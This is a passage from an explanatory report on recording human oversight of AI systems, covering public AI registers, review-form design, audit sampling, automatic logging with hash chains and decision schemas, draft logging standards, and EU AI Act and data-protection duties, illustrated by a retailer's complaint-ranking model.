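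*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared public registers from around the world by mapping their fields onto 23 common ones. In the UK records, organisations had filled in more than 99% of the fields that apply. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but average completion was 54.9%. The study's data, from the summer, included 133 UK records. A technology company's news desk counted 161 when it read the whole UK register in December 2026 (KBY Technologies, *58% of the UK Government’s New AI Tools Use Large Language Models*).

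Das and Guha measured whether fields were filled in, not whether the entries were correct or useful. Their results also depend on what counts as a field. For example, they do not list the UK among the registers with a field for risks, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, describe UK entries on impact assessments and risk reduction.

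Pi and colleagues also point out that organisations write their own entries, no outsider verifies them, and nobody faces a formal penalty for leaving a tool out. They give the example of a tool that two English police forces planned to use to grade the risk of future domestic abuse. Its record, published in 2022, lists 46 risk factors, but in place of an impact assessment it has a note that one would be provided before deployment. Someone counting completed fields could easily count that note as an answer. Nobody had updated the record by 2025, and Pi and colleagues had to learn from other sources that the police had put the tool on hold.

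Privacy International recommends the standard to the Home Office as a ready-made way to disclose tools such as IPIC. The Home Office would decide whether the entry mentioned the unequal rule for rejections.

### Improving a form

The retailer could start by requiring fewer fields. Das and Guha suggest that registers combine a small core of fields with extra modules, and the same idea works for reviews. Fields 1 to 6 could apply to every complaint, and the rest only to complaints that involve injury, fire or an override. The retailer might then drop a question it later needs, and judging by the EU database, few people would answer it voluntarily.

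It is hard to make agreeing with the model take as much work as disagreeing. The retailer could make field 7 compulsory for every decision, but "agree" is quicker to write than an objection, and the Saudi records show what people enter when a system requires reasons too often. Alternatively, reviewers could enter their own ranking before the form shows the model's, so that both take the same work. This would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so the retailer might do it only for a random sample of complaints, including some that the model ranked low.

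A form should also let people say that they did not do something, because "Not checked" is more useful to an auditor than an invented answer. Choosing that option has to trigger a further step, such as a second review, or it will become the easiest button to press, as "No Overridden Reason Selected" apparently did. If many reviewers choose it, they may have too much to do, which redesigning the form cannot fix. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

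The most direct remedy is to compare a sample of forms with the source material, as the medical researchers did. Someone who did not do the reviews would open the customer's e-mail, search for the earlier charger complaint and ask the safety team when the case arrived. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

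If 5% of the forms are false, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. The retailer would need to check about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checks also lose their value if staff know when to expect them. One respondent reported seeing colleagues change information before an audit and restore it afterwards. The retailer should choose the forms at random, without notice, and keep every earlier version of each, so that the original answer is still on record if a reviewer changes "no" to "yes" in the "similar cases" field.

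## How does a platform log prompts, outputs and reviewers' interventions?

A logging platform creates every entry automatically, just as the retailer's software filled in the first four fields of the charger form with data it already held. Engineers add code at each point where something relevant happens, and the code sends a short entry to a central store. Reviewers don't file anything themselves and may notice only a box for entering a reason.

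### The charger complaint, entry by entry

If the retailer had used a platform that Tuesday, its log might contain these entries:

| No. | Time | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10:02 | Complaint received | Full text of the e-mail |
| 2 | 09:10:03 | Prompt sent | Full complaint, instructions version 15, model version, settings |
| 3 | 09:10:05 | Output returned | "Low" |
| 4 | 09:10:06 | Queue updated | Complaint placed in the low-priority queue |
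| 5 | 11:08:31 | Complaint displayed | Reviewer's ID; the screen showed the full text and "low" |
| 6 | 11:10:12 | Override | "Low" changed to "urgent"; reviewer's ID; "Fire risk. Another of these last month, I think." |
| 7 | 11:10:13 | Queue updated | Complaint moved to the urgent queue |
| 8 | 11:10:40 | Escalation sent | Product safety team |
| 9 | 11:24:17 | Escalation opened | ID of a colleague in the safety team |

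The log contains several details missing from the folder. Entry 2 shows that the model received the whole complaint and that Friday's instructions (version 15) were active. Entry 3 preserves the model's answer, "low". Entries 4 and 7 come from the queue itself, so they show where the complaint actually was. If the queue software had crashed at 11:10, entry 6 would still show an override, even though the complaint would still be at the bottom of the queue.

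Each entry also includes the complaint number, so an investigator can use it to find these nine lines among the thousands that the platform wrote that morning. But if the first call to the model times out and the software tries again, one complaint has two prompts and possibly two different outputs. Each call therefore needs its own ID, repeated in the later entries, so that a reader can tell which output the reviewer saw.

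Engineers can already do part of this with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for operational records. A "span" records one operation, and a "trace" joins the spans that belong to the same request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treat each call to a model as a span, named after the operation and the requested model. But the charger's trace would normally end at 09:10:06, when the software finished its work, and the reviewer's click two hours later would start a new one. To connect the two, engineers have to pass the complaint number and the call's ID to the review screen and log them again there.

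Inaccurate clocks can also make events appear out of order. If the reviewer's computer runs three minutes slow and timestamps its own entries, the override appears to come before the complaint was on the screen. The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for entries to follow the order of events where this is technically feasible, and requires technical documentation to justify the accuracy of the timestamps. The simplest solution is to have one server timestamp every entry.

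### Where to capture events

According to the ISO/IEC draft, the logging software may be part of the AI system or a separate service connected to it. In practice, an organisation can put the software in any of four places, and each would show different information about the charger complaint.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the retailer's own application | The complaint number, the prompt and output, the reviewer's screen and every button the reviewer pressed | AI use in other programs |
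| At a gateway, a server that passes on all the retailer's calls to models | Prompts, outputs and times for every connected application | The override; also the complaint number, unless the application sends it |
| In an export from the AI provider | Calls made under the retailer's account, including those that bypassed the gateway | The queue, the reviewer and any calls to other providers |
| On the employee's device | Text that staff paste into a chatbot's website, even from a personal account | The ranking, which runs on a server; anything staff do on a private phone |

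Only the application can record the override fully. When the reviewer changed "low" to "urgent" at 11:10, no software called a model, so the gateway and the provider would have logged only the prompt and answer from 09:10. An organisation that buys a gateway to document human oversight may therefore have no record of its reviewers' interventions.

A gateway is still useful to an organisation with many AI applications, because engineers install it once and it logs all of them in the same way. They can also configure it to refuse any call without a case number. A provider's export is most useful as a check on the application's own log, because the retailer's engineers did not write the code that produces it. If the provider counts 5,000 calls on Tuesday and the application's log contains 4,800, somebody should look for the other 200. The contents of the export and how long it is available depend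 on the product and the contract.

Software on employees' devices can log uses of AI that bypass the organisation's own systems, such as an employee pasting grant descriptions into a public chatbot. It can also record private messages and everything else on the screen. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers, and that risk is greatest with device software. A retailer with one AI application should probably start by logging inside that application and not monitor employees' devices.

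A capture point can also log a request without storing its full text. The open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues built includes middleware, which is code that handles each request on its way to and from the application. For every request to a model, the middleware logs the time taken and a hash of both the request and the response, with an optional short preview. A hash is a fixed-length string of characters calculated from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different hash. An investigator who has the full prompt can hash it again to confirm that the model received exactly that text, but cannot recover a lost prompt from its hash. This protects customers' privacy, but the retailer then has to keep the complaints somewhere safe.

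### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit trail into three layers. The capture layer consists of "emitters", small pieces of code attached to existing tools that produce an event whenever somebody trains, tests, deploys or uses a model. The store layer keeps these events in order and allows additions but no changes. The use layer gives auditors tools to check that nobody has altered the log, filter it by model or period, compare two releases, and export a selection as evidence. The platform can also log each export, which leaves a record of who looked at what.

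All events share the same core fields: an event ID, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, IDs for the model, dataset and deployment, a details field, two hashes and, optionally, a digital signature. These fields suit questions about a model's history, such as which version was live in March, but they do not include an ID for the individual case. The retailer would have to put its complaint number in the details field or use what Ojewale and colleagues call a profile, an extension with extra mandatory fields for a particular sector. A profile can also require events to happen in a set order, such as approval before any deployment.

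Besides technical events, the log holds three types of human decision. An approval records that somebody authorised a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A risk waiver records a temporary or limited exception to a normal control. An attestation states that something is true, such as that testing is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the systems concerned, any conditions, and links to documents such as test reports.

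This would solve the retailer's problem of the approval e-mail in the manager's mailbox. At 15:40 on Friday the manager records an approval for version 15 of the instructions, with a reason ("refund requests are crowding out delivery problems") and a link to the test results. At 16:02 the deployment software logs that version 15 is live. An investigator who finds "version 15" in the prompt entry for the charger can look up both events. If the manager had approved the change without tests, the log should contain a waiver. If the approval had come on Monday, after the deployment, the order of the entries would show it.

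The log could be a database that blocks changes, a file that software can only add to, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. The last option matters because the retailer's supplier also has relevant records and may not want to share them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to its log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The retailer could then link its log to the supplier's entry without seeing the contents.

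The library is a proof of concept that implements only part of the design, but it shows that a developer can add this kind of logging to common tools with little code. Risk and compliance staff can enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line program that prompts them for the required details. The log is a plain text file with one event per line, and the library does not provide the encryption and access controls that confidential records would need. Ojewale and colleagues leave for future research how developers, auditors and regulators would use such a trail.

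More importantly for oversight records, the library mostly covers human decisions about systems. It has an event for the manager who approves new instructions but no dedicated event for the reviewer who changes "low" to "urgent". Ojewale and colleagues see the need for such records. In their example of a hospital where a model drafts visit notes, investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. A retailer that installed the library as it stands would have to write its own event for reviewers' changes.

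### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to it. The library uses a hash chain to make this possible. Software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. The library's hashing method, SHA-256, produces 64-character hashes, but this example uses invented four-character ones.

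| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10:05, model returned "low" | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 11:08:31, reviewer opened the complaint | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 11:10:12, reviewer changed "low" to "urgent" | 7c09 | e2d8 |

Suppose someone at the retailer wants to hide the two-hour wait and changes the time in entry 2 to 09:20:31. An auditor runs a program that recalculates every hash from the beginning. Entry 1 passes. For entry 2, the program combines the altered text with a41f and gets, say, 19b6. The log contains 7c09, so the check fails.

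A more careful forger would also change entry 2's own hash from 7c09 to 19b6. Entry 2 would then pass the check, but entry 3 would fail because it still lists 7c09 as the previous hash. To pass the whole check, the forger would have to recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it.

Someone with full control of the log can do that, and the forgery will pass every check. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a shorter chain that passes. The retailer can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside its control. If its external auditor received e2d8 on Tuesday evening, a rewritten log will no longer contain that hash in the right place. Ojewale and colleagues recommend having an outside timestamping service hold the reference, and suggest digital signatures for stronger protection.

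A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so if the reviewer typed a false reason at 11:10, the chain will preserve it.

### One record for each decision

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format for logging automated decisions that includes human overrides. A schema is a machine-readable definition of the fields a record must contain. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the model's output, any rules applied to it, links to other systems and the human's part in the decision. The closest open-source format records which policy a program applied and the result, but has no field for a human override.

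The proposed Decision Event Schema collects all this in one record per decision. Ten fields are mandatory in every record. The table shows them filled in for the charger, with one record for the model's ranking and a second for the override.

| Mandatory field | Record at 09:10 | Record at 11:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | 0.3.0 | 0.3.0 |
| Decision ID | D-20517 | D-20893 |
| Decision type | Complaint ranking | Complaint ranking |
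| Logic type (model, rules, a mixture or a person) | Model | Model |
| Output | Low | Urgent |
| Did an override occur? | No | Yes |
| Timestamp | Tuesday 09:10:05 | Tuesday 11:10:12 |
| Sequence number | 20517 | 20893 |
| Hash chain | Hashes of this record and the one before | Hashes of this record and the one before |
| Evidence tier (how much detail the record holds) | Lightweight | Full |

When a person overrides an automated decision, five more fields become mandatory: the original output, the new output, the time of the override, the person's ID and the reason. A record without the ID or the reason fails validation. If no override occurred, the record must omit the original output, the new output and the override time. The ID is a pseudonym by default, so the retailer needs a separate, protected list to identify the reviewer.

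One complaint needs two records because of the hash chain. Once the software has calculated a record's hash, nobody can add to the record without breaking the chain, so Solozobov puts later information into new, linked records. As with the blank forms, the software should write the first record at 09:10, whether or not anybody opens the complaint, and link the second to it. The schema already has a field for earlier decisions that fed into the current one, and "override" is one of the links it can record.

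Like the Home Office's rule and field 7 of the charger form, the schema doesn't require a reason when the reviewer agrees. It doesn't require the reviewer's name either, so the 09:10 record would look the same whether the reviewer had agreed with "low" or never opened the complaint. Solozobov lists "approval" as one type of override, so the retailer could record an agreement as an override in which both outputs are "low", but it would have to make this its own rule because the schema doesn't require it.

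The ten mandatory fields also leave out the complaint's text and the model version. A record at the lightweight tier is valid without them, but it would fail the single-case test because it wouldn't show which system was in force. The fuller tiers require details about the model and a risk level for the decision. The schema also has a field for a hash of the active configuration. The hash would show that the instructions had changed since Thursday but not their wording, so the retailer has to keep every version of the instructions separately.

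For machine-learning models, Solozobov's schema records the input, the output and who had authority to change it, but not the model's internal reasoning. Even a full record therefore does not explain why the model returned "low".

Solozobov designed the schema for financial fraud detection and similar systems and assessed it on paper, using other researchers' measurements to estimate how fast it might run. The schema suits the charger complaint because there is one prompt, one output and one reviewer. It suits AI agents much less well because they carry out tasks in several steps. An agent might read the complaint, look up earlier orders, ask a second agent to judge the danger and then issue a refund, and each step could leave its records in a different company's system. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, compares four kinds of system and finds that a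 simple rule-based program would fill five of the schema's six groups of fields almost automatically, and an AI agent none. This comparison was also made on paper by the schema's own designer, who has little reason to exaggerate how badly it fits.

### Capturing what the reviewer did

A platform can only record an intervention that produces a signal in the software. The most reliable signal is a click on a review screen with separate buttons for approving, editing, rejecting, escalating and stopping, because each click shows the reviewer's choice unambiguously. The software adds the time, the output on display and the reviewer's ID from the login, then opens a box for the reason if one is mandatory. If the reviewer presses the wrong button and then corrects it, the log should keep both clicks.

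A button also has to do what its label says. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection but the rejected action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the reviewer's decision controls what the software can do next. The two logs could look the same at the moment of the click, so the charger log has separate entries for the queue and for the safety team's receipt of the case.

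For longer texts, the platform can compare the model's draft with the version that goes out. Suppose the model also drafts a reply telling the customer to keep using the charger until the refund arrives. The reviewer deletes that sentence and adds a warning to unplug the charger at once. If the platform saved the draft before the reviewer started typing, software can list every deleted and added word, so nobody has to describe the edit. A reader still has to judge what the edit meant, because inserting the single word "not" may reverse the advice, while reformatting two lines of an address changes little. The comparison fails if the reviewer copies the draft into an e-mail program and finishes it there.

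Timing is easy to record, but it is also easy to define badly. Solozobov's schema includes an optional field for the time between the system's output and the human action. For the charger complaint, this is two hours and seven seconds, but almost all of that was time in the queue. The reviewer had the complaint on screen for one minute and 41 seconds. To separate queue time from screen time, the platform has to log when the complaint is displayed, which engineers often have no other reason to do. A reviewer may also leave a complaint open without reading it, so screen time is only an upper limit on reading time.

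A reviewer doing nothing is the hardest thing to capture. Many systems go ahead if nobody objects, for instance by sending all waiting letters at 17:00. The log should then show that each letter went out without a response from the reviewer, because a default label such as "approved" would record a decision nobody made. The draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. The retailer could apply this to its low-priority queue by expecting someone to open every complaint within a day and logging an event for each one left unopened.

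### The state of technical standards

If every supplier names its fields differently, an auditor has to learn each log from scratch, and the retailer has to rewrite its searches whenever it changes tools. To address this, OpenTelemetry's conventions specify exact field names for software developers, while the ISO/IEC and CEN draft standards set out what organisations' logging should achieve.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model calls, tool use, agents' steps, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model processes. Its *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* require the provider-name field to read "openai". The generative AI conventions are usable, but the project still labels them "Development". According to Wang (2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so they could change independently of its other conventions, and had made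 no official release from there by 21 August.

Those changes can make old records harder to find. Greptime (2026), a database company's account of the conventions, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so an auditor who searches only for the new name will miss entries written under the old one. Both names can appear in the same log, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* advise existing tools not to switch versions by default, but to offer the newest as an option. The retailer should store the version of the conventions with every entry.

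Greptime's list of changes includes no event for a reviewer's override. Version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, which is useful for scoring outputs but doesn't record who changed what and why. A platform that follows OpenTelemetry can therefore describe the 09:10 call in standard terms but must use its own fields for the 11:10 override.

A draft standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, includes overrides among the events a system can log. Under the draft, numbered 24970, a log entry typically contains a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the content and a level of severity. The draft lists "User override event" as an example of an event type. It groups the occasions for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and allows people to write entries by hand. It requires organisations to choose which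 events to log according to risk and to justify their criteria in the technical documentation, which must also explain what the system does if the log runs out of space.

The German technology association VDE explains in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft imposes no fixed schema, although an annex offers a sample structure. Two organisations could therefore both follow the standard and produce logs that no single program can read. VDE's summary of the required contents also deals largely with error handling, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. The charger's "low" would have no error code, because the software worked as intended and returned a valid answer. The retailer therefore has to make the override itself trigger a log entry.

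According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The remark about last month's charger is an example. After the first such case, the retailer might start logging the product number with each complaint, so that software can find similar complaints without relying on a reviewer's memory.

Neither formal standard is finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the ISO/IEC text had reached its final draft and that the text from CEN, the European standards committee, had gone out for comment. The European catalogue lists publication dates of June 2027 for the ISO/IEC standard and May 2027 for CEN's. CEN's draft builds on the ISO/IEC text and ties it to the EU's AI Act. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how a system was functioning, so that an authority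 or the provider can verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without recording anything about the reviewer. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the draft adds a separate clause on the people involved in review.

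## Does the law require automatic logs?

The law does not require automatic logs for most uses of AI. The EU's AI Act requires them only for systems it classes as high-risk, and only from December 2027. In the UK, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides, but they can do that with a form. Brandes explains that American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time. A dated memo can record those reasons as well as a log can.

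Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses that can make an AI system high-risk, including decisions about promoting employees. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. A shop's ranking of customer complaints falls under neither annex, so the Act doesn't require the retailer to log the charger complaint.

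Suppose the same retailer also buys an AI system that recommends employees for promotion. This one is high-risk. The Act calls the company that supplies it the provider and the retailer that uses it the deployer.

### What a high-risk system has to log

The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the legal text, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help people notice when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. The logs must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it and help the deployer monitor it in use.

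Article 12 does not list the fields that most high-risk systems must log. The appliedAI Institute concludes that the provider has to work out the necessary data from the system's intended purpose and risk assessment. For the promotion system, the risk of discrimination would probably justify logging the model version, the information it used about each employee and its recommendation. Logging must be automatic, so a folder or standard form is not a substitute, and the provider could not comply by giving the retailer a template to fill in.

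Both companies must keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Each company must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short. If the retailer decides on promotions in March and deletes the logs in September, it will have little to show an employee who challenges the decision in November. The EU's AI Office can also order a company to keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance, but only for systems the office supervises directly.

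The limit to logs "under their control" can leave the evidence divided between the provider and the retailer. If the promotion system runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls the record of each recommendation, while the retailer may control only the record of what its managers did next. Neither article gives the retailer a right to see the provider's logs, so the contract should give it access.

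Article 12 requires that the system be able to log, but it doesn't require the deployer to leave logging on. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs that the system generates, so a retailer that switched logging off would have nothing to keep. The retailer would probably still break the law, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation.

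### Does the Act require a record of overrides?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

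Neither article expressly requires anyone to record an override. A manager at the retailer could reject the system's recommendation, as Article 14 is meant to allow, without leaving a record.

There are two good arguments that the Act sometimes requires such a record anyway. One is based on the purposes of logging in Article 12. If managers overrode 40% of the recommendations about part-time staff but only 5% of those about full-time staff, that would be an obvious sign of possible discrimination, and a provider could hardly claim that overrides were irrelevant to monitoring the system. The other is based on the provider's instructions. Article 14 allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require managers to record every override with a reason, the retailer must keep that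 record.

A cautious provider would therefore include overrides in the log. But a form filled in by managers could satisfy an instruction to record reasons, because the instruction need not require software to write the record. Even a log that meets every legal duty may provide little evidence of how well anyone oversaw the system.

### When the duties start

The EU postponed these rules in the summer of 2026. The amendment, published on 24 July in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets two dates for Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26:

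- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, under Annex III.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, under Annex I.

The amendment is in force, according to its entry in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for abandoning the earlier date of 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change the wording of the four articles. The unofficial copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu already shows the new dates, but guides written before the change may be out of date.

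Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If the provider first put the promotion system on the market before December 2027, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the provider first marketed that type and model, so even a retailer that buys a copy in 2028 may have no duty to keep logs. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

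Some products may also face lighter duties. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it can then limit requirements in Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not Article 26. Machinery now falls mainly under its own EU regulation, and the Commission must add the relevant AI requirements, including those on logs, to that regulation by August 2028.

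### What Article 12 does not require

A common misreading of the law is that logs of high-risk systems in general must name the reviewer. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance document, for example, lists the minimum contents of such logs as including the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the identity of the people involved in human oversight.

These items come from the third paragraph of Article 12, which applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Under Article 14, the deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The log therefore has to identify them. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

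The list cannot apply to every system. The promotion system, for example, has no reference database and doesn't search for matches. BAUER GROUP's wording, "human oversight", is also broader than the law's. It could include a supervisor who never looked at the result in question, whereas Article 12 refers to the people who verified it.

The retailer may still want to log which manager reviewed each recommendation, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable without a name. But the manager's name is personal data, so the retailer needs a legal justification for keeping it, and it cannot use Article 12's biometric rule.

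Article 12 itself also doesn't require tamper-proof logs. It doesn't mention tampering, hashes, digital signatures or storage that nobody can overwrite, and neither do the rules on keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be secure against cyberattacks, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security that matches the risk to personal data. Both requirements may justify protecting a log against changes, but neither prescribes a hash chain. A database with restricted access and regular backups could be enough.

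Keeping a log that any manager can rewrite would still be unwise. Article 12 does not prescribe a hash chain, but one would help make the retailer's records credible if an employee accused the retailer of altering the evidence.

Official guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, also goes further than the text of the law. The agency recommends protecting logs against unauthorised changes and recording who has accessed them. It lists the user's identity, the model version and settings, the input and the output among common log contents. For a promotion system, it suggests logging the assessors' comments, the final decision and the justification. The agency states that its guide is not legally binding. Its suggestions would produce a much more useful record than the legal minimum, but a provider could leave some of them out and still comply with Article 12.

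### What regulators expect when someone overrides a system

Regulators have been more specific about overrides than the AI Act. The ICO's audit guidance suggests logging overrides and reviewers' considerations as one of its "ways to meet our expectations", so an organisation might satisfy the regulator by other means. The guidance doesn't require software to write the log automatically.

The ICO's concern comes from UK data protection law, which gives people rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. An organisation could try to avoid the rules on such decisions by having someone click "approve" without thinking. A log of overrides with reasons is some evidence that reviewers had real influence.

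The ICO also wants organisations to be able to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". This favours a standard form over a folder, because the retailer can sort forms by reviewer if it discovers that one manager rejected every pregnant employee who was recommended.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, went into more detail in May 2026. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* includes recording and analysing all overrides, auditing decision logs regularly, and having independent outsiders audit the system and its operators. It also suggests checking a fixed share of the logs, for example 10%, and including different outcomes in the sample.

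A random sample can miss a rare outcome entirely. If the promotion system assesses 300 employees and recommends 15, a random 10% sample of 30 cases has about a one-in-five chance of containing none of the 15. An auditor should therefore draw separate samples from the recommended and the rejected employees. Separate samples would also include decisions in which the manager agreed with the system, which a log of overrides leaves out.

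The checklist is an aid to self-assessment, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. An institution could tick every box and still break the law, or comply without following every suggestion. The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly is badly designed and should not be used until it is fixed. An institution may therefore need to withdraw a system even if reviewers record every override perfectly.

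### Sectors with older record-keeping rules

Under the AI Act, banks and other financial institutions that already have to document their internal governance under EU law must keep the logs of high-risk AI systems as part of their existing financial documentation. A bank therefore cannot put these logs in a separate archive and delete them after six months if financial law requires it to keep them longer.

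In medicines manufacture, the older rules may require a record even when the AI Act does not. The FDA and MHRA guidance from 2018 covers the records that manufacturers use to show they made a drug properly, though it has no special rules for prompts or for reviewing AI outputs. If a chemist relies on a language model's summary of test results when deciding whether to release a batch, an inspector would probably want the original results, the chemist's dated signature and a note of any problems found. The manufacturer would be wise to keep the summary and the prompt too.

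The chemist could do all this on paper, but a note written a week later would not meet the requirement. A folder can therefore be enough in a strictly regulated industry if staff add records as they do the work.

### How data protection law limits the log

In the EU, an organisation that logs everything to be safe and keeps it for years could break the GDPR. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applies this principle to AI training data in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation. The draft suggests defining precisely what to collect, filtering out unnecessary categories of data, and replacing names with pseudonyms where feasible. The guidelines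 are not about logs, but the same measures would work for them.

The AI Act does not override these limits. The 2026 amendment confirms that data protection law applies to personal data that organisations process to meet their duties under the Act. The six-month rule applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

Article 12's vagueness makes the conflict harder to resolve. If the article listed the full prompt as a mandatory field, the retailer could cite it when an employee objected. Because it doesn't, the retailer has to explain why monitoring the promotion system requires each type of data. The retailer can probably justify keeping an employee's performance ratings if the system used them, but probably not a manager's remark about the employee's divorce that was pasted into the prompt by accident.

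Keeping personal data in logs can also make it harder for people to obtain, correct or erase their data, or to object to its use, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that the law requires it to keep. This exception may protect the promotion system's logs once the AI Act's duties apply, but it offers much less protection for the log of the charger complaint, which the retailer keeps by choice.

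Suppose the customer who reported the smoking charger later asks the retailer to delete the e-mail. If the full text is inside a hash chain, deleting it will make the integrity check fail. If the retailer instead stores the e-mail separately and puts only its hash and a case number in the chain, it can delete the e-mail without breaking the chain. The remaining entries may still count as personal data if the retailer can connect them with the customer, so they need a deletion date too.

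The reviewers have rights too. A log showing that a manager spends 41 seconds on each promotion case is as useful for surveillance as for auditing. The EDPS suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, which the retailer can do without keeping every manager's individual timings for years. It could calculate the average each month and delete the timings, unless it needs them for a particular investigation.

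The retailer should therefore set a deletion date for each type of data instead of one date for the whole log. The model version and the wording of the instructions usually contain little personal data, so the retailer can keep them for a long time. It needs stronger reasons to keep full prompts and screen times that long. AESIA also says that organisations should document each deletion and must not destroy records involved in legal proceedings.

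EU regulators have been preparing joint guidance on how the two laws fit together. In June 2026, the IAPP reported that the final version could come by the end of the year. Until it does, an organisation that logs personal data should write down why, and for how long, it needs each type.

### The lowest sufficient level for each use

The table gives the least demanding way to keep each record. For the UK and for EU institutions, it reflects guidance rather than a binding duty to keep a log.

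| Use | Record | Lowest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a shop's complaints in the EU | No log under the AI Act | None under the Act; a folder if the retailer wants evidence |
| High-risk use, such as promotions, from 2 December 2027 | Automatic log of relevant events, kept for at least six months | Logging platform for the system; a form can hold the reviewer's reasons |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, from 2 August 2028 | The same, unless the Commission limits the duty | Logging platform |
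| Remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027 | Also the time of use, database, matching input and people who verified the result | Logging platform |
| Significant decisions about people in the UK | Overrides with reasons, and the considerations behind reviews | Standard form |
| Automated decisions in EU institutions | All overrides, with regular analysis and sampling of decision logs | Standard form for overrides; logging platform for decisions nobody reviews |
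| Medicines manufacture | Original data and a signed review, recorded at the time | Folder, if staff fill it as they work |

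## Why do automatic logs miss things?

A retailer can have a logging platform running and still lack the entry it needs. To record an event, software has to detect it, copy its contents, send them to storage and keep them there. Any of these steps can fail while the AI system keeps working normally, so nobody complains.

In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) sort logging gaps into five types: missing categories of event, missing fields or broken links between input and output, logs deleted too early, logging by hand or only for a sample, and logs that don't identify the system's version. They use the list to find gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. In tests on nine AI systems, their software caught every retention period below the AI Act's six-month minimum, which only requires comparing two numbers. But questionnaire answers contain what an organisation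 believes about its log, so they can't reveal entries that disappeared without anyone knowing.

### Calls outside the logged route

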